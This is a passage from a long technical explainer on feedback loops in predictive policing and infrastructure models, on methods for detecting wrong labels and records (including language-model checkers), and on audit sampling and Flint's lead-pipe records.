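Dividing the defects by the number of inspections does not always help. If the original 12 and 8 defects came from 120 and 80 inspections, both districts have a recorded rate of 10% and the city has no reason to prefer North. But if they came from 100 inspections each, the recorded rates are 12% and 8% purely by luck. Five more years of inspections bring North's rate down to about 10.3%, which is still above 8%, so the city does not go back to South. New inspections therefore correct the overestimate but not the underestimate, because the city inspects only where the recorded rate is higher.

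A fixed number of random inspections breaks this loop. The table compares three ways to use the 100 yearly inspections.

| Yearly inspections | Expected records in North after five years | Expected records in South after five years |
|---|---|---|
| All in the leading district | 62 | 8 |
| 80 in the leading district, 10 random ones in each | 57 | 13 |
| 50 random ones in each | 37 | 33 |

In the middle row the totals still favour North, so the city has to look at the random inspections separately. It makes 50 of them in each district over five years and can expect to find 5 defects in each, although chance could easily produce 3 in one and 7 in the other.

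### Results from predictive policing

Much of the research on such loops concerns predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur and the police patrol those places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer who visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of the incidents recorded so far. The officer finds an incident with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate, and only incidents the officer finds are added to the records. The process is equivalent to drawing a ball from an urn that holds balls of two colours, one for each area, then putting it back and adding another of the same colour if the officer finds an incident.

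This rule is less extreme than sending everyone to the leading area, but it doesn't reveal the true crime rates either. If the two rates are equal, the share of visits to each area settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting counts. With counts of 12 and 8, the first area's final share follows a beta(12, 8) distribution. It averages 60%, falls between about 49% and 71% two times in three, and has an 18% chance of being below half. An officer who chose areas at random would eventually find that the rates were equal.

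Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the area with the higher rate eventually receives all the visits. This can take a very long time. If each area starts with ten recorded incidents, and we ignore chance fluctuations, the same mathematics implies that the higher-rate area would need about 300 billion recorded incidents before it received nine visits in ten. With rates of 1% and 5%, it would need only about 160. So over any realistic period, small differences in rate matter less than luck in the early counts.

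Whether the outcome is bad also depends on the goal. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be allocated in proportion to crime. But a utility that wants to find as many defects as possible could reasonably send every crew to the worse district until few defects remained there.

Residents also report crimes, wherever the officer is. The next table applies the researchers' formula to two areas, with crime rates of 10% and 11%, assuming that residents in both report crimes in proportion to the true rates.

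| Weight given to residents' reports | Long-run share of visits to the 11% area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% (the correct share) |

Reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. When the true rates are this close, even a few reports remove most of the error. To remove the rest, the researchers discard some of the incidents that officers find. If 90% of visits go to one area, the program drops 90% of the incidents found there and 10% of those found in the other. This can't help South in the sewer example, because South has no new inspections.

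In the best-known simulation, Lum and Isaac (*To predict and serve?*, 2016) ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a policing software company, on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere, but drug use, as estimated from a national health survey, was spread much more evenly. The algorithm mostly flagged places already over-represented in the records. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes back into it. The gap between predictions for targeted and other places kept widening.

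Nobody measured the 20%, and the estimates of drug use assume that people commit drug offences near home. Lum replied to the objection about location in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The feedback does not depend on the drug-use estimates, because even representative records become unrepresentative once the algorithm directs patrols.

A field trial in Los Angeles found no sign that the algorithm made arrests more biased. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed days on which officers received patrol maps drawn by either an algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random. The ethnic breakdown of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests were roughly twice as high in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but so was crime, and arrests per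 crime were no higher. The Markup (2021) attributes this research to PredPol's founders.

The trial does not contradict the Oakland simulation, because its algorithm used burglaries and car thefts, which victims mostly report themselves. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue. Their comparison also cannot show whether the analysts' maps were biased to begin with. Because the maps alternated from day to day, the trial could not show how a feedback loop might build up under one method alone.

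### Bursts, slow leaks and repairs

A burst water main, like a reported burglary, enters the records because someone calls about it. The burst floods the street, and people phone the utility whether or not a model rated the main as risky. Residents may report bursts more readily in some districts than in others, but changing the utility's inspection plan does not by itself widen those differences. A break model trained on such calls, like the one in Syracuse, is therefore less exposed to the feedback loop.

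Like drug offences, slow leaks into sandy soil, cracked sewers and corrosion under pipe coatings usually enter the records only if someone looks for them. Some of these defects go unrecorded until the leak becomes a burst or the sewer collapses.

Sewer inspections also differ from the urn model because crews repair the defects they find, whereas the crime rates in the urn model never change. Suppose North has only 1,000 sewers, 100 of them defective. After five years of inspections, crews have found and repaired about 50, so about 5% of North's sewers are now defective, compared with 10% in South. A model that counts past defects still ranks North first, even though South is now in worse condition.

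### Pipes that disappear with their histories

Replacing pipes can also hide a model's correct predictions. If a city replaces most of a brittle batch because a model ranked it highest, the replaced pipes can no longer fail. If the city also deletes their records, survivor bias can cause the next model to rate the whole batch as reliable, because its data include only the pipes that survived.

The records can disappear in several ways. Egger, Scheidegger and colleagues (2013), in *Sewer Deterioration Modeling with Condition Data Lacking Historical Records*, describe utilities that overwrite a replaced sewer's record with the new pipe's data, or a repaired sewer's old grade with its new one. Sometimes nobody logs the repair, so the sewer's condition appears to have improved on its own.

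The researchers studied more than 6,700 concrete sewers belonging to a utility that had been replacing sewers extensively since the mid-1980s and no longer had condition records for the ones it removed. Of the sewers still in the ground, 6,383 were in the best of three condition classes, 334 in the middle one and only 4 in the worst. A deterioration model fitted to these data alone predicted that it would take about 440 years for half the sewers to reach the worst class. The prediction fell to about 95 years when the researchers also modelled past replacement.

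The correction uses the chance that a sewer stays in the ground to estimate how many sewers were originally good or bad. Suppose 60 of 100 old sewers are good and 40 are bad, and the utility replaces 10% of the good ones and 75% of the bad ones. The database then holds 54 good sewers and 10 bad ones, so only 16% appear to be bad. Dividing each number by the share that remained (54 ÷ 0.9 and 10 ÷ 0.25) recovers the original 60 and 40.

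The utility's data did not include those shares, and fast deterioration with frequent replacement leaves much the same sewers in the ground as slow deterioration with little replacement. Egger and colleagues therefore had to add the judgement of seven engineers and figures from the utility's replacement plan, which covered just four sewers in the worst class. The figure of 95 years is far more believable than 440, but nobody has watched these sewers for long enough to confirm it. The method also recovered the right answer from simulated data, but this was an easy test because the simulation followed the model's own assumptions and the true values were already the most likely ones in the researchers' prior estimates.

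For water mains, *Extension of pipe failure models to consider the absence of data* makes a similar correction by combining a model of failures with one of replacements. The combined model removed the bias in simulated data, where the true failure rate was known. *Modeling the Failures and Decommissioning of Water Mains and Water Service Lines* applies a related method to the small plastic pipes that connect buildings to the mains in Bordeaux, France. Adding temperature, water pressure and the type of disinfectant improved the model's forecasts of the network's yearly failure rate but not its ranking of individual pipes.

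Pipes still in service can also have failure histories that are missing their early years. Suppose a main laid in 1930 broke in 1958, 1976, 1989 and 2004, but the digital log begins in 1995. A model that counts the main's service from 1930 to 2025 will calculate a rate of one break in 95 years instead of four. If it counts service only from 1995, it will calculate one break in 30 years, much closer to the true rate of about one in 24 years.

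Starting the count in 1995 still leaves out the mains that the utility had removed by then. The Australian Water Association article on survival analysis calls for data linking every main, including decommissioned ones, to its recorded bursts. Without the removed mains, the survivors' break rate can still predict fairly well how those survivors will behave, but it is a poor guide to mains laid in 1970, because the utility has not yet removed the weak ones. An engineer who expects all the 1970 mains to be as reliable at age 90 as the survivors from 1930 will budget for too few replacements.

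## Finding wrong records by analysing the data

Excavation is slow and expensive, so a utility usually searches its data for suspicious records before it checks any pipe in the ground. Each method compares a record with something else, such as a rule, another database or the records of similar pipes, and misses any error that both contain.

Precision and recall measure how well a method finds wrong records. Precision is the share of flagged records that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong records that the method flags. If a table contains 100 wrong records and a method flags 50 records, 40 of them wrong, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%.

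### Rules and suspicious totals

In the simplest method, engineers write a list of conditions, and a program returns every row in a single table that breaks one. Some rows describe impossible objects, like the 30-inch seamless pipe at San Bruno or a plastic water main laid in 1920. Other rows do not fit the network. If a main stops two metres short of the nearest pipe, with no cap or hydrant at its end, the drawing is probably wrong. If a 12-inch main is fed only by a 2-inch pipe, one of the diameters is probably wrong.

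Rounded dates can be detected in the totals, but not in individual records. If a town laid pipes at a steady rate, about 10% of installation years should end in zero. If 37% do, someone probably rounded about 30% of the dates, since 30% plus a tenth of the other 70% makes 37%. Only about a quarter of the pipes recorded with a year ending in zero would really date from that year, and the count can't show which ones. A building boom in 1960 could also cause a peak without any rounding.

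A simple rule can find default values that a trained model misses. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits a collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which researchers use to test programs that sort documents into 16 categories. Some of the documents are placeholder pages that read "image not available online", and most of these are labelled as advertisements. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every placeholder in the test set as an advertisement, including the 11 placeholders that had other labels. A text search for the phrase finds these pages.

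A broken rule doesn't show which field is wrong. A plastic main recorded as laid in 1920 may have the wrong material or the wrong date. Rules also miss plausible false values, such as "ductile iron" for a cast-iron pipe laid in 1965.

### Disagreement between linked databases

A plausible value can still conflict with another database. A program can list these conflicts by matching rows from two tables on a shared identifier and comparing their fields. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of error found in the vehicle repair log of a Colombian industrial company. One is a wrong end date. For example, a log may show a bus in the workshop until 12 June when its odometer shows it driving again from 8 June.

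In another of the six errors, a technician types the tracking device's number into the licence plate field, so the repair doesn't match any vehicle. A utility that compares only matching rows will leave these records out of the comparison.

The check works best when the two databases have separate origins. Suppose each lists the wrong one of two possible materials for 5% of pipes, independently of the other. They will differ on 9.5% of pipes and both be wrong on only 0.25%. If the second database is a copy of the first, the two will never differ, and 5% of the entries will still be wrong.

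### Confident learning, step by step

If there is no second database and no rule applies, a utility can compare each record with those of similar pipes. Confident learning, a widely used method for this, needs only the recorded labels and a model's predicted probabilities. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) assembled the method from earlier ideas.

A hypothetical town has 1,000 mains, all laid in the 1960s, when both cast iron and ductile iron were available. The town used cast iron for its 600 narrow mains and ductile iron for its 400 wide ones. Clerks wrongly recorded 30 of the narrow mains, scattered across the town, as ductile iron.

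1. The utility trains a model to predict the recorded material from diameter and other features. It divides the pipes into, say, five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no pipe's own label affects its prediction. These are called out-of-sample probabilities. Since 570 of the 600 narrow mains have the label "cast iron", the model gives each narrow main a probability of about 95% for cast iron. It gives each wide main about 100% for ductile iron.
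2. Each material gets its own threshold, which is the average probability that the model assigns to that material among pipes with that label. The threshold is 95% for cast iron and about 93% for ductile iron. Separate thresholds compensate for a model that is generally more confident about one class.
3. The program counts each pipe by its recorded material and by the material whose threshold its probability reaches. If a pipe reaches both thresholds, the more probable material counts.
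4. It flags the pipes for which the two materials differ. After scaling the counts to match the number of pipes with each label, it also estimates the overall error rate.

| | Probably cast iron | Probably ductile iron |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as cast iron | 570 | 0 |
| Recorded as ductile iron | 30 | 400 |

Here the method finds all 30 errors and correctly estimates an error rate of 3%. In real data, the probabilities vary from pipe to pipe, so the results are less accurate. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used confident learning only to identify candidate errors, which people then reviewed.

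Northcutt and colleagues assume that errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on a case's true class.

### Watching how a model learns each case

Other methods use the order in which a neural network learns. The network tends to learn patterns that many examples share before it memorises exceptions, so it usually takes longer to learn a pipe's label when that label is wrong. These methods need the network's output for every example after each pass through the data.

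A well-known version is area under the margin. After each training pass, the program takes the network's score for the recorded label and subtracts the highest score for any other label. It averages this margin over all of training. Correctly labelled examples tend to have positive averages, and wrongly labelled ones much lower averages. To decide how low is suspicious, the program adds deliberately mislabelled "threshold samples". The cut-off is the 99th percentile of their averages, according to *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025).

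*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many methods for finding wrong labels in image and tabular data. Each method had to flag exactly as many cases as there were errors, which makes precision and recall equal. The most consistent method averaged the network's predicted probabilities over training and then calculated the margin. The table compares it with a standard version of confident learning. The last two rows cover tables of numbers, and the others cover collections of images.

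| Data | Wrong labels | Errors found by averaged predictions | Errors found by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20%, any wrong class | 93% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20%, one wrong class | 94% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20%, any wrong class | 91% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20%, one wrong class | 82% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10N | 9%, made by people | 77% | 63% |
| Clothing1M | 38%, real errors | 72% | 62% |
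| Letter recognition | 20%, any wrong class | 96% | 84% |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 20%, any wrong class | 69% | 59% |

Confident learning did much worse when all the errors in a class had the same wrong label. For the image collections in the table, averaged predictions found 72% to 77% of the real errors, compared with 82% to 94% of the artificial ones. The tabular data, which most resemble an asset register, contained only scattered errors, so these results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on a register with errors concentrated in one district. A utility also doesn't know in advance how many records are wrong, so it can't use that number to decide how many to flag, as the researchers did.

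### Measuring the influence of each case

Influence methods estimate how a model would change if it had been trained without a particular case. Retraining the model once for every case would take too long, so these methods approximate the effect from gradients. A case's gradient is the adjustment to the model's weights that would reduce the error on that case. Self-influence, the most common signal, adds up the squared size of this adjustment over training. A high total means the model had to change a lot to fit the case, which often happens when the label is wrong.

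*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) tested four influence signals on three image datasets and three tabular datasets. Self-influence was best at finding scattered label errors. It did worse when errors were few, and much worse when they were all in one class, especially if the model had been trained from scratch. The signal that added up each case's effects on a set of clean examples performed worst, because helpful and harmful effects cancelled out.

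Many of these signals fade once the model has memorised its wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a set of images, 39.4% of which people had mislabelled. After two passes through the data, the model's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels, almost exactly the true error rate. After 40 passes, they differed from only 0.6%. A utility that buys a finished model and checks how often its predictions contradict the records could therefore conclude that the records are nearly perfect.

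The remedy uses the pattern of the gradient, not its size. Memorising a wrong label shrinks the gradient, but the pattern still shows which weights the case would change. The program compares that pattern with the average for each class, replaces the label with the other class whose average is closest, and flags the case if the new label fits better. After 40 passes, this test still flagged 28.9% of the images, and across similar experiments at least 93% of the flagged labels were wrong.

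Most of the errors it missed were between similar classes. In a test with 1,000 classes, it found 97% of the labels that the researchers had changed to a random species but only 49% of those changed to a related one. A cast-iron pipe listed as ductile iron is more like the second case, since the two materials are easy to confuse.

### When a whole district makes the same mistake

Suppose the invented town's records contain one systematic error instead of the 30 scattered ones. The East district, which has 300 of the town's 600 narrow mains, recorded all 300 as ductile iron. If district is one of the model's features, the model learns that narrow mains are ductile iron in East and cast iron elsewhere, so every prediction matches the record. Confident learning then flags nothing and estimates that no records are wrong, when 30% are.

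Out-of-sample prediction doesn't help find these wrong records, because the other East pipes have the same false label. Methods that monitor training don't help either, because 300 identical examples are easy to learn. A method in an earlier experiment could keep pictures wrongly labelled "frog" for the same reason.

Removing the district from the features can expose the error. Half of the 600 narrow mains are then labelled cast iron and half ductile iron, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being cast iron. Checking whether the record matches the more likely material would be no better than guessing. Confident learning does better because its threshold for cast iron falls to 50%, while its threshold for ductile iron is about 79%. The 300 mislabelled mains reach only the cast-iron threshold, so the method flags all of them. Without the district, the error appears random, affecting half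 of all cast-iron mains regardless of their remaining features.

Soil type, pressure zone and map coordinates may also reveal the district, so the utility would have to remove those columns too. A simpler solution is to train the model on the other districts and test it on East. Every narrow main in those other districts is cast iron, so the model predicts cast iron for East's 300 narrow mains, and its predictions contradict all 300 records. This method fails if clerks in the other districts made the same mistake.

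Neither method can show that the flags are right. If East really had bought ductile iron for its narrow mains, its records would look the same and all 300 flags would be false. Digging up a few of those mains would show whether they are ductile iron.

### A test against 400,000 checked labels

Over about two years, seven student volunteers working with Larson and Leach checked all 400,000 labels on the tobacco documents and found that about 10.5% were wrong. These real errors followed a pattern. For example, 84% of the "letters" that the team relabelled were memos.

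Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test documents, using predictions from eleven models. The reviewers had found 11.8% of these labels wrong or doubtful, but the confident learning estimates ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%. Its precision was 40% to 57% and its recall only 11% to 23%. Among letters, where 31% of labels were wrong, it found about one error in eight. The most accurate of the eleven models found the fewest errors, probably because it had learned the mistaken filing conventions best. A utility's most accurate risk model may therefore not be the best one for finding wrong records.

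Removing a feature exposes errors that depend on it, as in East, but does little about other errors. In the same collection, the lawyers' identification codes appear on 92% of the pages, and a classifier that used only the codes put 69% of documents in the recorded category. Retraining eleven neural networks and two simpler models without the codes changed their average accuracy per category on documents from other sources by less than three points in either direction. Retraining on corrected labels raised it by 1.6 to 9.6 points.

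Models also lose accuracy when they are tested on another source. Models that used only the page image lost up to 28 points of accuracy on documents from outside the collection, while text models lost 3 to 4. If a pipe model trained in one city is wrong about 20% of the pipes in another city, where 5% of the records are wrong, most of the records it flags will be correct.

### Searching for unusual groups

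A pattern that covers a whole district or contractor can be easier to find in group totals than in single records. The program takes a table with columns for possible causes, such as district, contractor and decade. It compares each group's total with the total expected from similar pipes elsewhere, and lists the groups with the largest gaps. East would stand out because none of its 300 narrow mains is recorded as cast iron.

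A search through many groups will find some unusual ones by chance. Suppose a utility examines 200 combinations of contractor and district, each expected to log 12 breaks a year. If breaks are independent, one or two groups will log four or fewer by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the utility would have to flag only groups with one break or none. A contractor who files paperwork for only a third of its breaks would log four in an average year, and would go unflagged in about nine years out of ten.

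More years of records make missing reports easier to detect, although they don't improve a risk ranking. Over five years, the same contractor logs about 20 breaks when 60 would be expected, a gap that chance would almost never produce. Real breaks cluster in cold winters, so the utility should allow a wider margin before treating a low count as suspect. A contractor may also have a low count because fewer breaks occurred, even if no reports are missing.

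A search can miss a group of records if no column in the table identifies it. The reviewers of the tobacco documents had to check many pages before they noticed that press releases appeared in two categories, news articles and presentations. No field identified a page as a press release.

### Language models as record checkers

Large language models can read the free text that rules and statistical methods usually ignore. Dimidov and colleagues asked six of them to check simulated vehicle repair logs and gave them access to a correct list of vehicles and their daily odometer readings. The models received no examples of errors and had to accept each record, reject it or correct one field. The table gives the share of records for which two of OpenAI's models from 2025 chose the right action.

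| Record | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Missing value | 100% | 99.3% |
| Misspelt or invalid value | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| Vehicle from outside the fleet | 98.7% | 94.7% |
| Test entry, not a repair | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Wrong type of vehicle identifier | 27.7% | 9.3% |
| Wrong end date | 0% | 0% |

The models did well when the problem was visible in the record or needed one simple lookup, but did badly when they had to infer a contradiction with another table. A rule that flags any repair during which the odometer moves would have caught every wrong end date in these simulated logs. GPT-5 cost about 3 cents per record.

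Its 0.7% error rate on correct records would also matter more in a real log, where most records are correct. In a log of 10,000 records, 100 of them wrong, it would mishandle about 69 of the correct ones.

A language model can also check labels by assigning its own and comparing the two. Larson and Leach gave Meta's Llama 4 Maverick the text of each test page and the names of the 16 categories. Judging from their accuracy figures, its labels differed from about 76% of those that the reviewers rejected or doubted. For the eleven models trained on the faulty labels, the figure was only 24% to 38%. But Llama's labels also differed from about a quarter of those that the reviewers had confirmed, so only about 28% of the labels it flagged were ones the reviewers had rejected or doubted. The 76% may overstate how well it detects wrong labels, because many of the rejected pages fitted none of the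 categories and almost any answer would have differed from the label.

The comparison suggests that a checker finds more errors if it has not learned from the records it checks. Fan and Li describe an image model that did the opposite, proposing corrections to the labels it had trained on. Among the labels that the method scored as most likely to be correct, the model's proposals matched the recorded label 99.7% of the time but were right only 74.7% of the time, so the model approved many wrong labels.

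A language model with no such training can still repeat an error already in the text. If a technician overlooked a worn bearing and wrote only "fuse failed", the model will confirm the code for a fuse failure.

Missing information can bias a checker as well. When Islam and colleagues deleted values from a table of census records, the models they used to label the records often shifted towards the more common class, which in a failure log would be "no failure".

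### Flagged records that are rare but correct

When applied to failure records, these methods largely confuse the unusual with the wrong. Take the earlier network of 2,000 old segments, which fail at 5% a year, and 8,000 newer ones, which fail at 1%, but suppose this time that the log correctly records all 180 failures.

A perfect model gives each old segment a 5% chance of failure and each newer one a 1% chance. Both are below 50%, so comparing the model's predictions with the records would flag all 180 real failures as errors. Confident learning sets its thresholds at about 3.2% for "failure" and 98.2% for "no failure". It then wrongly flags 1,900 intact old segments as probable failures and the 80 real failures on newer segments as probable false records.

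The method breaks down because it relies on the features nearly determining the true label. In the theory of Northcutt and colleagues, the ideal prediction for a case depends only on its true class. That is a reasonable approximation for a pipe's material, which diameter and date may largely reveal, but a poor one for failure, because one of two identical pipes lying side by side can break this year while the other doesn't.

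Experiments also partly support the objection. Myrtakis and colleagues made one class rare in each of their three tables without changing its labels. On average, these correct but rare cases had higher self-influence than ordinary ones. In one table, they ranked as the most suspicious cases by self-influence after the first pass through the data, although the measure rarely singled them out over the whole of training. Among the tobacco documents, only 1.5% of the labels on résumés were wrong, and about 60% of the résumés that confident learning flagged had correct labels.

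Pickler and colleagues included credit-card fraud, which is normally rare, but first reduced the data until a third of the cases were fraudulent. Their results therefore don't show how well the methods work when the important cases are scarce.

The harm depends on what the utility does with the flags. A clerk would need a few days to check the 80 flagged failures against their work orders, and would find that they were real. If the utility deleted them automatically, the newer segments would appear never to fail.

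## Measuring record error with excavations and independent sources

Searching the data gives a utility a list of suspicious records, but the utility still has to find out which of them are wrong and how many errors the search missed. Checking the record of a buried pipe usually means exposing the pipe. Excavation can't verify the record of a past incident, so the utility has to compare that record with a second source. Both kinds of check are too expensive to apply to every record, so utilities check a sample and estimate how many of the remaining records are wrong.

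### Designing an audit

An audit starts by defining what counts as an error. If a map shows a main 30 cm from its true position, a digger could hit it, but a model that predicts breaks would be unaffected. An audit for the model might count only wrong materials and installation dates that are off by more than ten years. The utility should write the definition down before anyone digs, because crews that decide case by case may excuse some mistakes and not others.

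The utility then picks records at random, even though it would be cheaper to look at pipes that crews are exposing anyway. Those pipes have mostly failed, and crews may already have corrected their records, as reviewers suspected had happened with British gas mains. Such a sample would make the register look better than it is. A sample of records also can't reveal pipes missing from the register, so the utility has to survey randomly chosen stretches of street to find them.

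If one group of records is suspect, the utility can sample it more heavily. Suppose a register lists 10,000 pipes, and a contractor with a poor reputation laid 1,000 of them. The utility digs up 50 of the contractor's pipes and 50 of the other 9,000, choosing at random within each group. It finds that the records are wrong for 20 of the contractor's pipes (40%) and one of the others (2%).

Of the 100 records checked, 21 were wrong, but 21% is far too high an estimate of the register's error rate because half the digs went to a tenth of the pipes. Weighting each group by its size gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2%, or 5.8%. The standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, most of it from the larger group, where the one error found represents 180 records. Putting more digs in the larger group would therefore give a more precise estimate of the total, though an equal split is better for testing whether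 the contractor's records are worse than the rest.

### How much a clean sample proves

An audit that finds no errors still gives an upper limit on the error rate. If a share p of all records is wrong, the chance that n random digs find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 5% and 60 digs, that chance is 4.6%, so after 60 error-free digs the utility can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 error-free digs. In such audits, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of digs. If one of the 60 digs finds a wrong record, the limit rises to 7.7%.

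The 5% limit applies to the whole register, not to each group in it. A district with 2% of the assets gets about one of the 60 digs on average, and about 30% of the time it gets none. Every record in that district could be wrong and the overall error rate could still be 2%, which is within the limit. Establishing a 5% limit for the district would take about 60 digs there. Doing the same in 20 districts would take about 1,200, so it makes sense to start with the districts that the data analysis has flagged.

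### What the survey grades establish

Surveyors can check a pipe's position without digging, and two standards grade how well they have done so. The American standard is ASCE 38, from the American Society of Civil Engineers, and the British one is PAS 128, from the British Standards Institution. Both use four main grades:

- **D** rests on existing records and people's recollections.
- **C** adds a site visit, in which the surveyor matches the records to visible features such as valve covers and manholes.
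- **B** requires detection from the surface, usually by ground-penetrating radar or an electromagnetic locator.
- **A** requires someone to see the pipe, in a hole or an inspection chamber.

PAS 128 also assigns accuracies to the higher grades. The table gives those from the 2014 edition, as listed by Metje, Hojjati and colleagues (2019) in *Improved underground utilities asset management*.

| Grade | Basis | Horizontal accuracy | Depth accuracy |
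|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pipe seen | 50 mm | 25 mm |
| B1 | Detected by both radar and electromagnetic locator | 150 mm or 15% of depth, whichever is greater | 15% of depth |
| B2 | Detected by one of them | 250 mm or 40% of depth, whichever is greater | 40% of depth |
| B3 | Horizontal position detected by one of them | 500 mm | None stated |
| B4 | Surveyed but not detected, so the route is assumed | None stated | None stated |
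| C and D | Records, with or without a site visit | None stated | None stated |

The American grades express a professional's judgement of relative uncertainty, according to *Discussion of SUE & ASCE 38*, a presentation by Jeffries, who chairs the society's committee on the subject. For grade B, the surveyor must plot the detected position to within 0.2 feet (60 mm), but the pipe itself may be several inches from that position. Grade B does not cover depth. T2 Utility Engineers' *Utility Myths* explains that a hole alone does not earn grade A; the surveyor must also look for records of the pipe's size and material, trace the pipe to verify its function and survey its exact position.

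Metje and her co-authors tested the British grades on a car park in Southampton. Four companies surveyed it in March 2015 using the same utility records, and the researchers then dug 14 trial pits. The companies found similar lengths of water pipe and telecoms cable, but one found 19 m of electricity cable and another 168 m. Depths graded B1 often fell outside the 15% tolerance. The researchers argue that detection by two instruments makes it more certain that something is there without making the measured depth more accurate, and that the standard should separate confidence in detection from accuracy of depth.

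The greater limitation for a risk model is that grades B to D mainly cover position. Radar does not distinguish cast iron from ductile iron, so someone normally has to see the pipe to check its material. Even then, the result applies only at the hole. At San Bruno, a hole dug a few metres from the badly welded pieces could have shown sound pipe.

### Estimating missing incidents from two lists

Two incomplete lists of the same incidents can help to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose excavators in a city report 120 strikes on buried pipes in a year, pipe owners report 90, and 60 strikes are on both lists. The owners reported 60 of the excavators' 120 strikes, or half. If they also reported half of all strikes, their 90 reports imply a total of 180. The two lists contain 150 different strikes (120 + 90 − 60), so 30 are on neither. Biologists, who use the same method to count animals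 that they catch, mark and catch again, call it capture–recapture. The general formula is

total = (number on list 1 × number on list 2) ÷ number on both.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a strike more or less likely to be on the other. That is often false, because a severe strike that floods a street is likely to be on both lists, while one that only scrapes a coating is likely to be on neither. The next table shows how 225 strikes could produce the same three counts.

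| | Severe | Minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of strikes | 75 | 150 | 225 |
| Reported by excavators | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Reported by owners | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| On both lists | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| On neither list | 3 | 72 | 75 |

The formula still gives 180, so it accounts for 30 of the 75 missing strikes. The usual range for chance error, roughly 161 to 199, doesn't correct this because it also depends on the lists being independent. If the reports record severity, the city can apply the formula separately to severe and minor strikes, which gives the correct totals of 75 and 150. It can't do this for a cause of dependence that nobody recorded.

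Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Suppose the true total is 180, but owners leave out half of the 60 strikes that would have been on both lists because excavators have already reported them. The owners' list shrinks to 60 and the overlap to 30, so the formula gives 240. The estimate also rises, from 180 to 216, if missing addresses prevent the city from matching 10 of the original 60 pairs.

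The three counts alone cannot show which of these errors is present. The city could visit a random sample of excavation sites, find out where strikes occurred and check how many are on either list.

### Flint's records and the first excavations

The best-documented comparison of old pipe records with excavations comes from Flint, Michigan. In April 2014 the city switched to river water without treating it properly, so its pipes corroded and residents drank water with elevated lead levels for nearly two years. The city then set out to replace its hazardous service lines, those made of lead or galvanized steel. Each line has a public portion, from the main to a valve at the kerb, and a private portion, from the valve to the house.

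*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes the search, which the researchers joined in 2016. Officials had found more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in the water department's basement, along with annotated maps that students digitised. The researchers compared the city's records with lines that crews had since replaced or inspected.

| City record | Lines checked | Copper in both portions | Lead or galvanized steel in at least one portion |
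|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,489 | 75% | 25% |
| Copper/lead | 1,076 | 10% | 88% |
| Galvanized or other | 2,094 | 5% | 93% |
| Lead | 84 | 29% | 68% |
| Unknown | 2,034 | 7% | 90% |

The first row shows why an audit needs to define error. An entry of "copper" could refer to the whole line or only one portion. In 258 of the hazardous lines in that row, the private portion was copper and the public portion was lead. If "copper" meant only the private portion, those records were correct, and the error rate falls from 25% to about 7%. None of these percentages applies to the whole city, because officials had chosen many of the homes expecting to find lead.

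The early excavations also covered an unrepresentative set of homes. In a pilot project, 33 of 36 homes had hazardous lines. By late September 2016, 165 of 171 further excavations (96%) had found lead in the public portion of the line, although the records had shown lead at only 40% of those homes. Officials had picked homes with high lead levels in the water and with vulnerable residents, and most were in three neighbourhoods. The results showed that the records were unreliable there, but they could not be used to estimate how much lead was in the rest of the city.

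The researchers therefore asked for a cheaper and more representative check. A hydrovac truck loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it out, making a small hole beside the kerb valve that exposes both portions of the line. An inspection could cost as little as $250, compared with $2,500 for a full excavation that found only copper. The researchers chose the homes using both statistically representative samples and targeted inspections. The trucks couldn't dig through pavement, so 20% to 25% of the attempts failed. If lines under paved ground differ from the others, the sample is still somewhat biased.

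### How the model ranked homes

The researchers' model had two stages. The first, a sum of small decision trees like the Syracuse model, estimated each home's chance of having a hazardous line from the property's age, value and location, the old records and water test results. The second adjusted these estimates by voting precinct, pulling those for precincts with few inspections towards the city average. The model recommended replacing the highest-probability lines first.

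The researchers proposed choosing homes to inspect by a weighted lottery that favoured those the model was uncertain about. They simulated it on 6,506 homes where crews had already identified the lines. In the simulation, 98% of replacement visits found a hazardous line, compared with 81% in the actual programme.

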